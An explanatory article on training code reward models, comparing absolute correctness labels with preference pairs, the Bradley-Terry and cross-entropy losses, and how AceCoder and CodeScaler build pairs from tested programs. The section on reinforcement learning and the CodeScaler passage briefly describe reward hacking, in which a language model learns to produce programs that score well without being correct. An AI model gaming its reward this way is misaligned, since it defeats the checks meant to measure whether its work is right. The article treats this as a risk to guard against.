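# Training code reward models from relative rankings or absolute correctness labels

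## What is a code reward model, and where does its training signal come from?

A code reward model is a neural network that takes a programming problem and a candidate program as input and returns a number for how good the program is. In most work, "good" means correct, meaning that the program does what the problem asks. The network estimates this from the text alone, without running the program. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls such a model a ranker, while *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward model" and "execution-free verifier" interchangeably.

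Developers use code reward models to choose among several programs that a language model has written for the same problem. They also use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Training a reward model requires many programs, each labeled for quality. A computer can produce these labels by running tests, whereas people have to label essays or summaries.

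### From a problem to labels

APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests, contains a small task that Inala and colleagues print as an example. The task is to write a function, `next_perfect_square`, that returns the first perfect square greater than its integer argument. Four tests come with it: the inputs 6, 36, 0 and −5 should give 9, 49, 1 and 0. Suppose a language model, asked for several solutions, writes these four:

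| Program | 6 | 36 | 0 | −5 | Pass rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raises k from 0 while k² ≤ n, then returns k² | 9 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | pass |
| B: returns `(int(n**0.5)+1)**2` | 9 | 49 | 1 | error | 0.75 | fail |
| C: like A, but stops as soon as k² ≥ n | 9 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | fail |
| D: like A, with a colon missing | error | error | error | error | 0.00 | fail |

Program B is the dataset's reference solution without the check for negative numbers. Given −5, it tries to convert a complex number to an integer, which raises an error in Python. Program C accepts a square equal to the argument, so it returns 36 when given 36.

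To get these results, a testing program runs each candidate in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), for example, every solution runs in a separate process with a limit of 10 seconds and 2 GB of memory, which stops infinite loops. The results can be turned into a strict label, where only a program that passes every test gets a "pass". They can also be turned into a pass rate, the share of tests passed, which keeps more detail. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward* uses the pass rate minus a penalty for syntax errors, crashes and timeouts, so program B would lose points for both the failed test and the crash.

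These are all absolute labels because each applies to a single program. They also yield preference pairs, which mark one of two programs for the same problem as better. The strict labels give three pairs, each ranking A above one of the other programs, while the pass rates rank all four programs and give six pairs.

Producing such labels in bulk mostly takes computing time. Inala and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each APPS training task and ran them all. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, produced about 70,000 correct programs and 320,000 wrong ones, while the much smaller GPT-Neo 125M produced 10,000 correct and 370,000 wrong. A model can also write the tests. In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests per question and threw out every test that a stronger model's solution failed. That left 1.38 million tests for some 87,000 questions.

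The labels' accuracy, however, depends on the tests. Without the test on −5, program B would be labeled "correct". *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured how often this happens on HumanEval, a well-known benchmark. With 80 times as many tests, the success rates of the 26 language models studied fell by up to 28.9%. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, compared with about 105 in its extended version. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that errors from weak tests are unlike random noise, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

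Tests can also reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection built from real GitHub issues, where each program to judge is a patch to an existing codebase. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes, often because it checked for behaviour the issue never requested. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong, counting only those whose fault was confirmed by a runnable counterexample. Both kinds of error carry over into preference pairs built from test results. If an incorrect program B passes a weak test suite, no pair ranks a correct program A above it, and B enters the training data as an example of correct code.

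### Why predict what a test run would show

Despite these faults, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes test results as the reward widely considered most reliable for coding agents that fix real software. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises developers to base rewards for code generation on execution wherever possible. The reason to use a learned reward model instead is that executing the code is sometimes impossible or takes too many resources.

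In everyday use, someone who asks a coding assistant for a function rarely supplies tests for it. Inala and colleagues add that the project's dependencies may not be installed, that half-written code often can't run, and that a generated program might delete files. The developers of a reward model run and test programs while they build its training data, so its users can score new code without running it.

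Good tests are also scarce. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the main collections of contest problems contain 13,000 and 25,000 problems. Synthetic collections are far bigger (KodCode has 447,000), but their machine-written tests tend to miss corner cases because there is no trusted solution to check them against. Zhu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model once on 24,000 verified problems and once on nearly twice as much KodCode data. Its average score was 14.41 with the verified problems and 11.51 with KodCode. The two collections differ in their problems as well as their tests, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

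Using a reward model can also save time. Zhu and colleagues compared their reward model, CodeScaler, with CURE, a method that writes eight unit tests per problem and runs eight candidate programs against them. CURE took 3.20 seconds per problem and CodeScaler took 0.31, excluding the time to write the candidates, which both methods share. About two thirds of CURE's time went into writing the tests. If the tests already existed, CodeScaler would be about three and a half times as fast instead of ten, since execution alone took 517 seconds over the 467 problems and scoring took 146. A system can also combine scoring and execution, as in *ExecuCritic* (2026), where a learned critic ranks the candidates and only the top few go to the sandbox.

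Shum and colleagues give another reason to use a reward model. A pass-or-fail result is the same for every failing program, whether it missed one edge case or everything. A reward model's continuous score can distinguish between such programs, but whether it does so correctly depends on the model's training.

### Architecture and uses

Most code reward models are built from ordinary language models. A language model processes text in small units called tokens and computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. Normally its last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The score is r = **w** · **h**, where **h** is the hidden state at the final token and **w** is the vector of learned weights. Developers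 use the final token because its hidden state is the only one computed from the whole problem and the whole program. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common design, and Zeng and colleagues built their AceCode-RM models this way from instruction-tuned code models.

In one variant, Shum and colleagues keep the original last layer and prompt the model to answer YES or NO to whether the program solves the task. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers, so it lies between 0 and 1, whereas a linear head can return any number.

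The simpler of the two uses is best-of-N selection. A language model samples N programs for a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the user keeps the program with the highest score:

y* = argmax R(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

where x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th program and R is the reward model. Zeng and colleagues tried this with 64 programs per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over their benchmarks, a program picked at random was correct 36.4% of the time. The choice of their 7-billion-parameter reward model was correct 49.3% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have reached 72.3%. The reward model thus recovered a little over a third of what was there to gain. For this use, only the order of the scores within one problem matters.

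The usual form of reinforcement learning for code, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no reward model. The language model in training samples programs for a problem, the sandbox runs the tests, and a program typically earns 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the rewarded programs more likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this step, compares each program's reward with the average of its group, the programs sampled for the same problem, so a group in which every program fails contributes nothing to the update. A code reward model can replace the sandbox, with its score used instead of the 1 or 0, which allows training on problems that have no tests. The danger is reward hacking, in which the language model drifts towards programs that score well without being correct.

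### Label, loss and interface

Discussions of "pointwise" and "pairwise" reward models often conflate three separate decisions. The first is the type of label, which can be absolute, such as "program B fails", or relative, such as "program A is better than program B". The second is the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A pointwise loss compares one program's score with that program's label, while a pairwise loss depends on the difference between two programs' scores. The third is the interface, or whether the finished model takes one program or two as input.

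The terms vary between works. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "pointwise" and "pairwise" to describe a model's interface. It cites Eurus-RM as an example both of training on preference pairs and of a pointwise model. These descriptions are consistent because the network scores each program in a pair separately during training, and only the loss compares the two scores. After training, the network still takes one program and returns one number.

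The code reward models introduced so far differ in their labels and losses but share an interface:

| Work | Label, from test runs | Loss | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inala and colleagues | pass or fail, or the type of error | pointwise | one program |
| Shum and colleagues | pass or fail | pointwise | one program |
| Zeng and colleagues | pairs derived from pass rates | pairwise | one program |
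| Zhu and colleagues | pairs derived from pass or fail | pairwise | one program |

Absolute labels also provide a relative ranking whenever a problem has programs with different labels. The ranking alone isn't enough to recover the absolute labels, because one program can be better than another even when both are wrong, as with B and C in the example above.

### Two lines of work

The two losses have separate histories. Training on right-or-wrong labels goes back to work on school math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the probability that a solution was correct. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest, which helped about as much as making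 the language model 30 times larger. Inala and colleagues applied the same method to code, running tests instead of checking answers. Training on pairs comes from work on human preferences. People can usually say which of two summaries of an article they prefer, even though nobody can mark either one as correct, and a preference model learns from many such choices.

Correctness labels for code can also be used to train a reward model on relative rankings, by pairing correct programs with incorrect ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) is an early example. The study collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests from public GitHub repositories, replaced the function bodies with ones written by language models, and ran the tests. It then trained a preference model on pairs of correct and incorrect versions, without collecting any human preferences. The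 paper says that predicting whether each example is correct would be better for labels of this kind, but it kept the pairwise loss because its main focus was preference modelling. The resulting model ranked programs about as well as a language model trained only to imitate the correct ones. The study did not train a pointwise model on the same functions, so it could not show which loss made better use of the labels.

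## What do absolute labels and pairwise comparisons each ask the model to learn?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two losses in *MARTI-MARS²* by training a reward model with each on the same programs. Several language models each wrote eight programs for every problem in a collection of coding tasks, and the researchers turned the test results into pass-or-fail labels for one loss and preference pairs for the other. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) also trained a code verifier with both losses in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*.

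### Pointwise losses

A linear head can return any number, so a pointwise loss first converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Large positive numbers give values close to 1, and large negative numbers give values close to 0. Let r be the reward model's score for one program, and let c be that program's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Binary cross-entropy is

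L = −[c · log σ(r) + (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(r))]

where log is the natural logarithm. For a correct program only the first term counts, and the loss is −log σ(r). For an incorrect one it is −log(1 − σ(r)). The loss is near 0 when the model gives the true label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Cross-entropy trains the model to estimate the probability p that a program is correct, so the score r becomes the log-odds of correctness, log(p / (1 − p)). For example, if the model gives ten programs the same score and seven of them are correct, the average loss is lowest when σ(r) = 0.7. If the label is a pass rate, c can be any number from 0 to 1 and the loss formula stays the same. Lambert also describes a version that computes the loss at every token of the solution, each time against the same final label, which is how Cobbe and colleagues trained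 their math verifier.

Wang and colleagues used squared error for their main reward model:

L = (σ(r) − c)²

Its average is lowest at the same probability, 0.7 in the example. But it can never exceed 1, so it penalizes a single confident mistake far less than cross-entropy does.

### Pairwise losses

The Bradley-Terry loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their model every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e^r turns this probability into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the better program wins:

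L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the score of the better program and r⁻ is the score of the worse one, both for the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this loss as logistic regression on reward differences. It has the same formula as the cross-entropy loss for a correct program, except that the difference between the two scores replaces the single score.

Other pairwise losses treat the gap differently. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) tested several on general preference data, but none beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss overall. In the table, Δ is r⁺ − r⁻, and T, γ and m are positive constants that the developer chooses.

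| Loss | Formula | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | widens it, with less and less force |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | −log σ(Δ/T) | the same, on a scale set by T |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ · log σ(Δ) | the same, with less weight on pairs already in the right order |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | widens it up to m, then stops |
| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | moves it towards m from either side |

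Meta's Llama 2 used another variant, −log σ(Δ − m), where the margin m was larger for pairs with a stronger preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

The Skywork-Reward experiments also included cross-entropy on each member of a pair, with the preferred answer labeled 1 and the rejected one 0. This pointwise loss on relative labels is harmless when one program is correct and the other is not, because the labels are then true. If both programs are wrong, the loss trains the model to score the less faulty one as correct.

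### One set of scores under both losses

Take a new problem with four sampled programs, unrelated to the perfect-square programs discussed earlier. Programs A and B are correct, and C and D are incorrect. A reward model gives them these scores:

| Program | Label | Score | σ(score) | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after adding 3 to each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
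| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 0.030 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.313 | 4.018 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.313 | 2.127 |
| Mean | | | | 0.557 | 1.545 |

Each correct program forms a pair with each incorrect one, which makes four pairs:

| Pair | Gap | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | 0.313 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.049 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Mean | | 0.384 |

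Adding 3 to every score doesn't change the gap in any of the four pairs, so the mean Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.384. Mean cross-entropy rises from 0.557 to 1.545, and mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.435. The programs also stay in the same order, so three of the four pairs are still ranked correctly and best-of-N selection still picks A. But if σ(r) above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "correct", the number of programs classified correctly falls from three to two, because all four are now predicted to be correct.

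The amount added can differ from one problem to the next, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f depends on the problem x but not on the program y, then a factor e^f(x) appears in both the numerator and denominator of every preference probability and cancels. Preference pairs therefore determine only the differences between scores within one problem. A score of 2 might belong to the best program for one problem and the worst for another without affecting the loss. All the pairwise losses in the table above share this property because they depend only on Δ.

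In practice, a single network scores all problems, and its initial weights and architecture influence the offset for each, so the offsets are not random. But the pairs provide no signal to correct an offset that predicts correctness poorly. This matters when a user compares scores across problems or checks them against a fixed threshold.

Developers can set the offset by convention. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models, which requires comparable scores, so it adds a penalty, η(r⁺ + r⁻)², to the loss for each pair, where η is a small positive number. The penalty draws the midpoint of each pair towards zero. In the example, its average (leaving out η) is 3.1 for the original scores and 54.1 for the shifted ones, so training would now favor the original scores. Zero then marks roughly the middle between a problem's correct and incorrect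 programs, but the scores are still not probabilities of correctness. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on pointwise data don't need this adjustment.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, took a simpler approach. It added one constant to all of its reward model's scores so that answers written by people averaged 0. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it can't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

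### Does a good estimate of correctness also give a good ranking?

A model that learned every program's exact log-odds of being correct would also minimize the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose programs i and j are correct with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, independently of each other, and tests show that exactly one of them is correct. The odds that it is program i are pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) to pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). The logarithm of these odds is the log-odds of i minus the log-odds of j, which is the difference in scores that minimizes the loss. The converse fails, because a model can get these differences right while the scores within each problem are all off by some constant.

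For imperfect models, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a weaker link: reducing the mean squared error of the individual scores lowers an upper bound on the expected error in pairwise preferences. A model can still have a lower pointwise loss than another and rank programs worse. A model that gave all four example programs a score of 0 would have a cross-entropy of 0.693, less than half that of the shifted scores, but it could not rank any of the programs, while the shifted scores put three out of four pairs in the right order.

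### How training moves the scores

Training changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score shows how strongly one step pushes that score up or down. For cross-entropy the upward push is c − σ(r), the distance between the label and the predicted probability. For a Bradley-Terry pair, the better program receives an upward push of 1 − σ(Δ) and the worse one an equal push downwards. In the example, before dividing by four to get the mean, the pushes are:

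| Program | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after adding 3 | Bradley-Terry, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| B (correct) | +0.38 | +0.03 | +0.80 |
| C (incorrect) | −0.73 | −0.98 | −0.89 |
| D (incorrect) | −0.27 | −0.88 | −0.23 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradient on B's score depends only on that score and B's label. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, it is twice as large because C, an incorrect program, scores higher than B. The Bradley-Terry gradients also sum to zero, so they spread the four scores apart without raising or lowering their average. The cross-entropy gradients need not sum to zero, and after the shift they act almost entirely to lower the scores of C and D, which corrects the offset.

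The push on a pair fades as its gap grows, from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on pairs that the model can't yet separate. The push is stronger for pairs in the wrong order, such as B and C, and approaches 1 as the error grows. If a faulty program passed weak tests and the model rightly scores it low, the mislabeled pair therefore gets one of the strongest pushes in the batch.

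Mislabeled programs affect cross-entropy in much the same way. With squared error, the push on the score has an extra factor, σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), that shrinks when the score is very high or very low. For an incorrect program with a score of 4, cross-entropy gives a downward push of 0.98 and squared error gives one of 0.035. A model trained with squared error is therefore less affected by wrong labels, but also slower to correct its own confident mistakes.

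### How much data is in a set of pairs?

Suppose a language model writes 16 programs for a problem and 4 are correct. Pointwise training gets 16 labels. Pairwise training can match each of the 4 correct programs with each of the 12 incorrect ones, which makes 48 pairs. In general, k correct programs out of N give k(N − k) pairs. This number is largest when half the programs are correct and zero when all or none are. If the language model fails every attempt at a problem, pairwise training therefore gets no pairs from it, but pointwise training still gets 16 labels, all 0.

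The 48 pairs are not independent, because knowing which four of the 16 programs are correct settles every comparison. There are only 1,820 ways to choose those four programs, whereas 48 independent comparisons could turn out in about 281 trillion ways. This dependence also means that one wrong label can produce many wrong pairs. If one of the 12 incorrect programs passes the tests by luck, 1 label in 16 is wrong. The labels then produce 55 pairs, and 11 of them, a fifth, rank one incorrect program above another.

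Treating comparisons from the same prompt as separate data can harm training. For InstructGPT, human labelers ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, each answer appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training answers at the expense of new ones. The overfitting stopped when they processed all comparisons from a prompt together. This also saves computation, because the network can score each program once and reuse the scores. For 48 pairs drawn from 16 programs, it reads 16 programs instead of 96. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, also keeps the answers to a prompt in one batch where they fit and never repeats an answer in another batch.

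*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a model was trained to judge research hypotheses on pairs drawn from scientists' ratings of five hypotheses each. Adding pairs implied by others (if the first beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third) raised training accuracy to nearly 90%, but test accuracy stayed below 60%. Pass-or-fail labels produce no such chains, since under them no program can be better than one program and worse than another. Their pairs overlap because the same program appears in more than one pair.

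The way a developer averages the loss also decides which problems dominate training. Consider four problems with 16 programs each:

| Correct programs | Pairs | Share of training, averaging over labels | Share, averaging over pairs | Share, averaging within each problem first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 15 | 25% | 12% | 33% |
| 4 | 48 | 25% | 38% | 33% |
| 8 | 64 | 25% | 50% | 33% |

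Averaging over all pairs favors problems of middling difficulty for the language model that wrote the programs. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, a reward model for math solutions, average within each problem first:

L = (1 / (|P| · |N|)) · Σ log(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

P is the set of correct solutions to a problem, N is the set of incorrect ones, and |P| and |N| are their sizes. The sum runs over every i in P and j in N, and each term is the Bradley-Terry loss written another way. Every problem with both kinds of solution now counts equally, but some programs can count for more than others. If only one program is labeled correct, it appears in all 15 pairs and receives all of the upward push on scores, so a wrong label on it would make every pair for that problem wrong.

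### Listwise losses and ties

A listwise loss scores the whole set of programs for a problem at once. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the simplest one adds up the losses of all pairs in the list, so Li and Zhu's loss is also listwise. Others use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from two items to any number. This model fills a ranking from the top down. Each program has a weight e^r, and its chance of taking the next place is its weight divided by the total weight of all programs not yet placed. The product of these chances is the probability of the full ranking, and the ListMLE loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

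ListMLE needs a complete order, which pass-or-fail labels don't supply. In the four-program example, the labels place A and B above C and D, but don't rank A against B or C against D. Four complete rankings fit these labels, and a developer would have to pick one arbitrarily. With the scores given earlier, the ranking A, B, C, D has a loss of 1.68, while B, A, D, C has a loss of 4.47. Both rankings fit the labels equally well, so the difference in loss is noise that the model would be trained to fit. Li and Zhu chose their pairwise loss to avoid this, because it never compares two correct solutions or two incorrect ones.

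Another option is to keep the Plackett-Luce model and add up the probabilities of all the rankings that fit. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) does this to train language models directly, and the same calculation works for a reward model's scores. This sum accounts for the overlap between pairs. With one correct answer, two incorrect ones and equal scores, the correct answer comes first with probability 1/3, whereas treating the two comparisons as independent would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the four-program example, the joint probability that A and B both come above C and D is 0.31, against 0.21 from multiplying the four pair probabilities.

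Leaving tied programs out of the comparison is different from training the model to score them equally. Under Li and Zhu's loss, A may stay far above B forever. *WebGPT* (2021), in which people compared answers to questions, kept ties in the training data as "soft 50% labels". The loss for a tied pair is then

L = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest at Δ = 0, so each tie draws the two scores together. ListNet, another listwise loss, has a similar effect on ties. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and compares them with target shares derived from the labels, and programs with equal labels have equal targets. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) used it to train reward models that rank explanations. Cross-entropy also moves all correct programs towards the same target, though it does so without comparing them.

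A developer who thinks equally correct programs differ in quality can use more information to rank them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that fix software. It groups an agent's attempts at a task by test outcome, compares attempts within each group, and fits a Bradley-Terry score to every attempt. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons, and a tournament-style schedule reduces this to 20. The fitting procedure re-centers the scores after every step because these comparisons also don't determine the scores' offset.

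## How are preference pairs built from sampled solutions?

AceCoder and CodeScaler both use pairs of tested programs, but they differ in where the tests come from, which model writes the programs and which pairs they keep.

### AceCoder: pairs from machine-written tests

Zeng and colleagues started with 124,006 entries from three public collections of Python code. Many of the questions were too loosely specified to test, so they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a short exercise that a single function could solve without a database or other outside resource. In the same prompt, they asked it for about 20 tests, each with a fixed input and expected output.

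GPT-4o-mini had to predict the tests' expected outputs, and many of its predictions were wrong. To filter the tests, the researchers used a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to write one program per question. They kept only the tests that program passed and dropped any question with fewer than five tests left. That left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

The filter makes the tests for a question consistent with one another, because a single program passes them all, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. Suppose the larger model's solution to the earlier perfect-square task mishandles negative numbers, as program B did. The filter then deletes the correct test on −5, and program B passes every remaining test.

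For each question, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct then wrote 16 programs. This is also the model that Zeng and colleagues went on to turn into their main reward model. After running the programs, they kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The better program passes more than 80% of the tests.
- Its pass rate is more than 40 percentage points above that of the worse program.
- The worse program passes at least one test.

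The 80% threshold is meant to ensure that the preferred program is mostly correct. The 40-point gap is required because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is better. The last condition excludes programs that fail every test. Many of these had only a small syntax error or a missing package, so a score of zero was weak evidence about their logic.

Here is the rule applied to eight made-up programs for a question with 20 tests:

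| Program | Tests passed | Pass rate | Ranked above | Ranked below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | E, F, G | – |
| B | 18 | 0.90 | F, G | – |
| C | 15 | 0.75 | – | – |
| D | 13 | 0.65 | – | – |
| E | 11 | 0.55 | – | A |
| F | 6 | 0.30 | – | A, B |
| G | 1 | 0.05 | – | A, B |
| H | 0 | 0.00 | – | – |

All eight pass rates differ, so ranking every program by pass rate would produce 28 pairs. AceCoder's rule keeps five of them. Programs C, D and H don't appear in the reward model's training pairs. C and D pass too few tests to be the preferred program in a pair and too many to be the rejected one, and the rule excludes H because it passes no tests.

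Across the whole dataset, the rule produced 307,509 pairs from 46,618 questions. Training on them once took 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

### How well AceCoder's reward models choose

Zeng and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on programs from three language models. The table shows average scores across their benchmarks with 64 programs per problem. "Greedy" is the score of the single program a model writes when it always takes the most likely next token.

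| Model that wrote the programs | Greedy | Random choice | 7B reward model | 32B reward model | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 36.4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

Greedy decoding is the fairer baseline, because a user without a reward model would take the greedy answer rather than a random sample. The 7-billion-parameter reward model beat greedy decoding by 13.8 points with Mistral, 8.4 with Llama and 2.6 with Qwen. On HumanEval, where Qwen's greedy answers were already right 91.5% of the time, the reward model's choices were slightly worse, at 90.9%.

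General-purpose reward models helped much less. With 16 programs per problem from Llama, the best of the three that Zeng and colleagues tried scored 42.5, compared with 47.7 for AceCoder's 7B model. Another of the three scored 37.3, which was below greedy decoding.

The researchers also trained a reward model without filtering the tests. With 16 programs per problem, filtering raised the average from 45.2 to 47.7 on Llama's programs and from 56.6 to 57.6 on Qwen's. Filtering helped on every benchmark with Llama's programs, but with Qwen's the unfiltered version did better on HumanEval, by 3 points on the edition with extra tests. Filtering removes whole questions as well as bad tests, so cleaner labels may not explain all of the improvement.

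The choice of starting model mattered more than the filter. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.6 on Llama's programs, while one built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 47.7. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger amount of code in Qwen2.5-Coder's original training.

### CodeScaler: pairs from a reinforcement learning run

Zhu and colleagues avoided machine-written tests by using DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems, most of them from programming contests. Its developers kept a problem only if it had at least five tests and an official solution that passed them all.

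Zhu and colleagues took the programs from a reinforcement learning run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder with GRPO for 250 steps, sampling eight programs at a time for each problem. GRPO runs every program to compute its rewards, so the labeled programs were a by-product. The model improved during the run, so the programs varied widely in quality. The researchers discarded everything from the first 100 steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest.

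Their rule is simpler than AceCoder's. A program that passes every test ranks above any program for the same problem that fails at least one. In the table of eight programs, A would rank above all seven others, including B, which fails only two tests and is an example of good code under AceCoder's rule.

Zhu and colleagues then added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to another, randomly chosen problem. They applied this to about 30% of the data to stop a language model from earning a high reward with polished code unrelated to the question.

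Ordinary pairs do little to stop a reward model from ignoring the problem. Both programs attempt the same problem, so the model can rank many pairs correctly from the code alone, for example by favoring programs that check for empty input. Mismatched pairs make that strategy fail. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are correct programs for problems x₁ and x₂, and each is used as the mismatched negative for the other problem. The model must then score y₁ above y₂ on x₁ and y₂ above y₁ on x₂. A model that ignores the problem gives each program one fixed score, so its combined loss on the two pairs can't fall below about 1.39, which it reaches when the scores are equal. A model that uses the problem can bring the loss close to zero. Random matching rarely produces such an exact swap, but the effect is similar when many programs are preferred on their own problem and rejected on another.

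Pairs whose rejected solution comes from a different problem train a reward model to judge relevance, which is much easier than judging correctness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score single steps of reasoning, notes that such negatives are often too easy because their content is unrelated. For example, a reward model can reject a sorting routine offered for a shortest-path problem without checking whether the routine sorts correctly. To learn to recognize bugs, it still needs failed attempts at the same problem.

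Zhu and colleagues built CodeScaler by fine-tuning Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong general-purpose reward model, on these pairs. The training raised the model's average score in best-of-8 selection over four benchmarks from 41.2 to 44.2. AceCoder's 7B model scored 40.5 in the same test, but it differs from CodeScaler in its starting model as well as its pairs.

Test quality also mattered. When the researchers took their programs from a run on KodCode, whose tests are machine-written, the resulting reward model worked less well for reinforcement learning.

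### Whose programs should the pairs contain?

Both groups describe their data as on-policy, but they use the term slightly differently. Zeng and colleagues sampled from the model that became the reward model, while Zhu and colleagues sampled from a model in the middle of reinforcement learning, the setting in which CodeScaler would later supply rewards. Zhu and colleagues' choice makes sense because a reward model should train on the kinds of mistakes it will have to score.

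AceCoder's results give little sign that a reward model must be trained on programs from the same model whose programs it will rank. Its 7B reward model was trained on Qwen's programs, yet it recovered 43% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice on Mistral's programs, 36% on Llama's and only 24% on Qwen's. Other factors may explain the lower figure for Qwen. Qwen is the strongest of the three, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and a reward model built from Qwen may share them. A clean test would keep the questions fixed and change only the model that writes the training programs.

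A separate decision is whether the two programs in a pair should come from the same model. *CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), published before large sets of tested programs were common, used two models and did not test their programs. A language model first wrote descriptions of code files from GitHub. A 6.7-billion-parameter model and a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the same family then each wrote a program for every description, and *CodePMP* always treated the larger model's program as the better one. This scaled to 28 million files and 19 billion tokens.

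Labeling the larger model's program as the better one is often inaccurate. Suppose the larger model solves 60% of tasks and the smaller one 40%, independently of each other. The two programs are then both correct or both wrong in 48% of pairs, and in 16% only the smaller model's program is correct. A reward model can also lower its loss by recognizing which model wrote the code, which doesn't help when all candidates come from one model. Yu and colleagues used the pairs only as a first stage before training on math and logic problems. This stage raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on math pairs from 87.8% to 92.7%. They suggested using execution feedback to make the pairs more accurate.

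*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a testbed for code verifiers, uses programs from eight language models. Each comparison includes programs from only one model, because candidates in best-of-N selection also come from a single model.

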